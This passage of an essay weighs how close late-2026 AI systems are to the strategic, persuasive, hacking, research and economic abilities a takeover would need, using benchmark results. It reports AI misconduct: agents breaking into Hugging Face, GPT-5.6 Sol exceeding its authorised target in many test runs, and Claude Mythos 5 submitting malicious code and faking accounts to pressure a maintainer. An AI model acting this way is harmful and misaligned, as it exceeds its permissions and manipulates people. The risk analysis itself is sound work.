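No standard test covers strategy as a whole, so the best evidence comes from forecasting, which any long plan depends on. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems predict many kinds of events. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Four weeks earlier, bots held first, fourth and fifth place, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year before, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

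Metaculus also runs a direct match between ten professional forecasters and ten bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring 2026 match, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the bots lost. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives the bots' scores as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94 per cent of the time.

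The match may slightly overstate the bots' skill, because the spring bot team consisted of those that had finished in the top ten, and some may have got there by luck. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, and Wilson found that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

ForecastBench, the test that TakeOverBench uses for political strategy, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction markets, it became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters'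 median. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year.

Entrants also see the current market price for these questions, and could do quite well by copying it. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This matters for strategy because a secret plan has no market price to copy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint and adds that, in its own small sample of client work, language models have not matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

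Skilled forecasters may also be poor at choosing what to do. A strategist has to compare what would happen after each of several possible actions, most of which nobody will ever take. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the things that researchers have yet to test properly. A strategist's opponents might also change their plans to defeat a forecast, which isn't a problem when predicting Tesla's deliveries.

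In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people, who negotiate alliances in the game and often betray them. It finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had general-purpose models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. The models played one another, so the results don't show how well they would do against a government. AI matches the best people at short-term forecasting, but nobody has shown that it can plan a long campaign against capable human opponents.

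### Social manipulation

The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics. For a 2025 paper in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved. A conversation with a model moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a static message written by AI. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which persuasion method to use did so by up to 27 per cent.

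Packing the conversation with facts and figures was the most persuasive method. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, but special training made more difference than size. A developer could therefore probably make a model specialized in persuasion from a fairly modest general model.

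Unlike that experiment, another 2025 study, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, compared a model with human persuaders. Each persuader tried to steer a quiz player towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more players to follow its advice than the human persuaders did, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one, even though the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than experts such as barristers or diplomats, and the players had little reason to defend a quiz answer.

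Both experiments therefore show AI outperforming fairly weak competition at persuading people who had agreed to listen. Changing someone's survey answer is also much easier than getting an official to break the law. An AI system could make up for a low success rate by approaching many people at once, but anyone who refused could report it.

Persuasion is also the competency with the oldest public evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and the best result TakeOverBench lists for its persuasion game is Gemini 2.0 Flash's 60 per cent, which has not been updated in 13 months. The models of December 2026 are much better at most tasks that researchers measure, so they are probably better at persuasion too, though how much better is unknown. The improvement may be small if there is a limit to how far one conversation can change people's opinions on most subjects.

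### Hacking

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking skill that the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for the model with its safeguards removed. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model at hacking. Some of those flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, so OpenAI made another version of the test from flaws less than three months old. Astra's score fell to 39.0 per cent and Sol's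 to 5.5 per cent. The familiar flaws had evidently raised both models' scores and made the gap between them look smaller.

During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. In a separate assessment, human experts found that the model could get past the defenses of hardened browsers and operating systems. These findings are better evidence than a benchmark score because the software was real and its defenders had tried to make it secure.

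OpenAI compares Astra's scores with those of other models but gives no scores for human hackers, so it is hard to say exactly where the best hackers would rank. Few individual specialists could find new flaws across so many kinds of software. Because Astra works without guidance, many copies could also search at once. By Bostrom's standard for hacking, Astra is probably closer to a superpower than any AI system is in the other four areas.

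It is much less clear that Astra could defeat the world's defenders combined. Breaking into a network is only part of an operation, as the Bangladesh robbery showed, and defenders have AI too. OpenAI lets the public use Astra to review and repair code, blocks requests to build attacks, and plans to give security professionals wider access. Attackers could still have the advantage for a while, because a model can find a flaw in hours but hospitals and power companies may take months to install the fix.

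The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer already provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a test modelled on that incident, Astra has since stayed within its authorised target in every run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it in 48 per cent of runs. Astra's improved behaviour offers no protection from a person who steals a similar model and trains it to attack.

### Technology research

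AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer and no laboratory is needed. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 35.4 per cent of the hardest section of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version five months later. Between those two results, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported on First Proof, a set of ten problems that the models could not have seen before. The best model solved six, below the standard of top mathematicians.

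For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered the figure to 240, and soon afterwards Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result on large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that a proof of that version made without AI was announced the same day. AI can now help mathematicians with problems that had been open for more than 160 years, though in this case it did not clearly outperform mathematicians working without it. Ngo had used the hypothesis to illustrate how little mathematics people needed to dominate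 the planet. If he is right, the proof is stronger evidence about future science than about an AI system's present chance of taking control.

Technology also has to work outside a computer. In November 2026 OpenAI had GPT-6 models design proteins to attach to particular target molecules. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and for about 11 per cent of the designs. That rate can be good enough for a researcher, who could test 100 designs and expect about 11 to bind. But specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose among the candidates, and a protein that binds still needs much more work to become a medicine. The scenario that Bostrom borrowed from Yudkowsky needs proteins that assemble into a working machine, which are much harder to design.

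*GDPx*, a newer benchmark by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), suggests that AI's broad technical expertise is still patchy. It covers eleven areas, including chip design, materials science, biology and cybersecurity, and the best model scores 12 per cent. Near-perfect scores in mathematics have therefore not carried over to every technical field. The problems are meant to challenge the best models, however, so the score does not measure how much of an engineer's job AI can do.

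AI is far from outperforming all the world's laboratories combined, and in fields that depend on experiments it cannot do so by reasoning alone. But an attacker might need to excel in only one field.

### Economic productivity

Two tests of how well AI does paid work give very different results. GDPval, developed by OpenAI, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including jobs in finance, healthcare and government. Each task takes experienced professionals seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent.

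The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a paying client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.5, which did well on GDPval, passed on only 6.3 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, at 15.8 per cent. When the index began less than a year earlier, the best result was 2.5 per cent.

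The models' success rate on the index did not fall as the work got longer, so the length of the projects does not obviously explain the difference in results. The kind of work matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects require a model to operate design software and judge how the result looks or sounds. A model that can write a large program may still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

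The models are also poor at checking such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human judges, and it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which anyone who opened the file would have noticed. An AI system managing other AI systems would need to catch such failures, and missing them would also be a serious problem in a long plan for taking power.

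Price is less of an advantage for AI than it might seem. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per attempt. If it spent the full budget every time and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of attempts, each acceptable project would cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking the work. The actual cost was probably lower, since most attempts did not reach the limit, and falling prices could soon change the comparison. The leading models are also several releases newer than those tested.

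Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and gathered the files. A system trying to earn money for itself would have to do this too.

Use of AI outside the tests is growing quickly. OpenAI found that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many requests to its most advanced models in November as in April (Newsroom America, 2026), but more requests do not necessarily mean more useful work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, or a little over half a per cent of the country's annual output. AI is therefore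 furthest from Bostrom's standard in economic productivity.

### Comparing the five

The table gives a rough judgement of where the leading systems stood in late 2026. "Unknown" means the evidence above includes no fair comparison.

| Competency | Against a typical professional | Against the best experts | Against the rest of civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Ahead at short-term forecasting | Level at forecasting, unknown at planning against opponents | Far short |
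| Social manipulation | Ahead of ordinary people, unknown against professionals | Unknown | Far short |
| Hacking | Ahead | Probably level or ahead at finding and exploiting flaws | Unknown, but defenders have AI too |
| Technology research | Ahead in mathematics, uneven elsewhere | Ahead on many mathematical problems, behind in much laboratory science | Far short |
| Economic productivity | Level on well-defined documents, behind on most freelance projects | Behind | Very far short |

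All five competencies have probably improved since 2025, but at different rates. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within months of each other and tested both on the same tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Attacks using flaws less than three months old | 5.5% | 39.0% |
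| Hardest section of FrontierMath | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| MedChemBench, on medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench, on the life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The general score and the biology scores hardly changed, while the success rate in hacking rose sevenfold. The tests differ in difficulty, so a ten-point rise in one need not equal a ten-point rise in another. Even so, a regulator who watched only the general score would have seen no reason to look at Astra again. Claude Opus 5 had a general score of 63.1, higher than Astra's, but solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in a test of analysing software without its source code, where Astra solved 88.0 per cent. Some of that gap may come from Claude refusing to help with security tasks.

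Different companies' models lead in different areas. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra was the best at hacking and mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest general score and did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging test of expert knowledge. An earlier Claude model led the Remote Labor Index, on which Astra had not yet been tested. But these are all general-purpose models, and the company that leads in hacking is close behind in most other areas. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, although they would not have predicted such uneven jumps from one model to the next.

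Specialised systems still lead in forecasting, though Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical specialised system as a general model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Most of these systems are therefore not the separate gadgets Pinker had in mind. The program makes a large difference. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a general Claude model with little more than a news search came 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters in the spring Metaculus Cup. A few months later, a bot with a more elaborate program won the summer cup.

 

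Such programs also make it easy to turn a general model into something more dangerous in one area. A start-up with little money can build on a model that another company spent a lot of money to train. Alexander met a founder who said his forecasting system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. People whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it, so this may be partly luck. If the claim is true, a system that forecasts only about as well as the best people can already make a useful sum without anyone hiring it to do a job.

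Of the competencies that researchers have measured well, economic work lags the most, mainly because models struggle to use visual software and check their own results. Astra scored better on computer use, so this gap may narrow soon. Long-term strategy may lag even further, but the tests are too poor to tell. Neither weakness would necessarily stop an attack that combines two stronger skills. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted. A test of only its hacking or only its persuasion would have missed how it used one to help the other.
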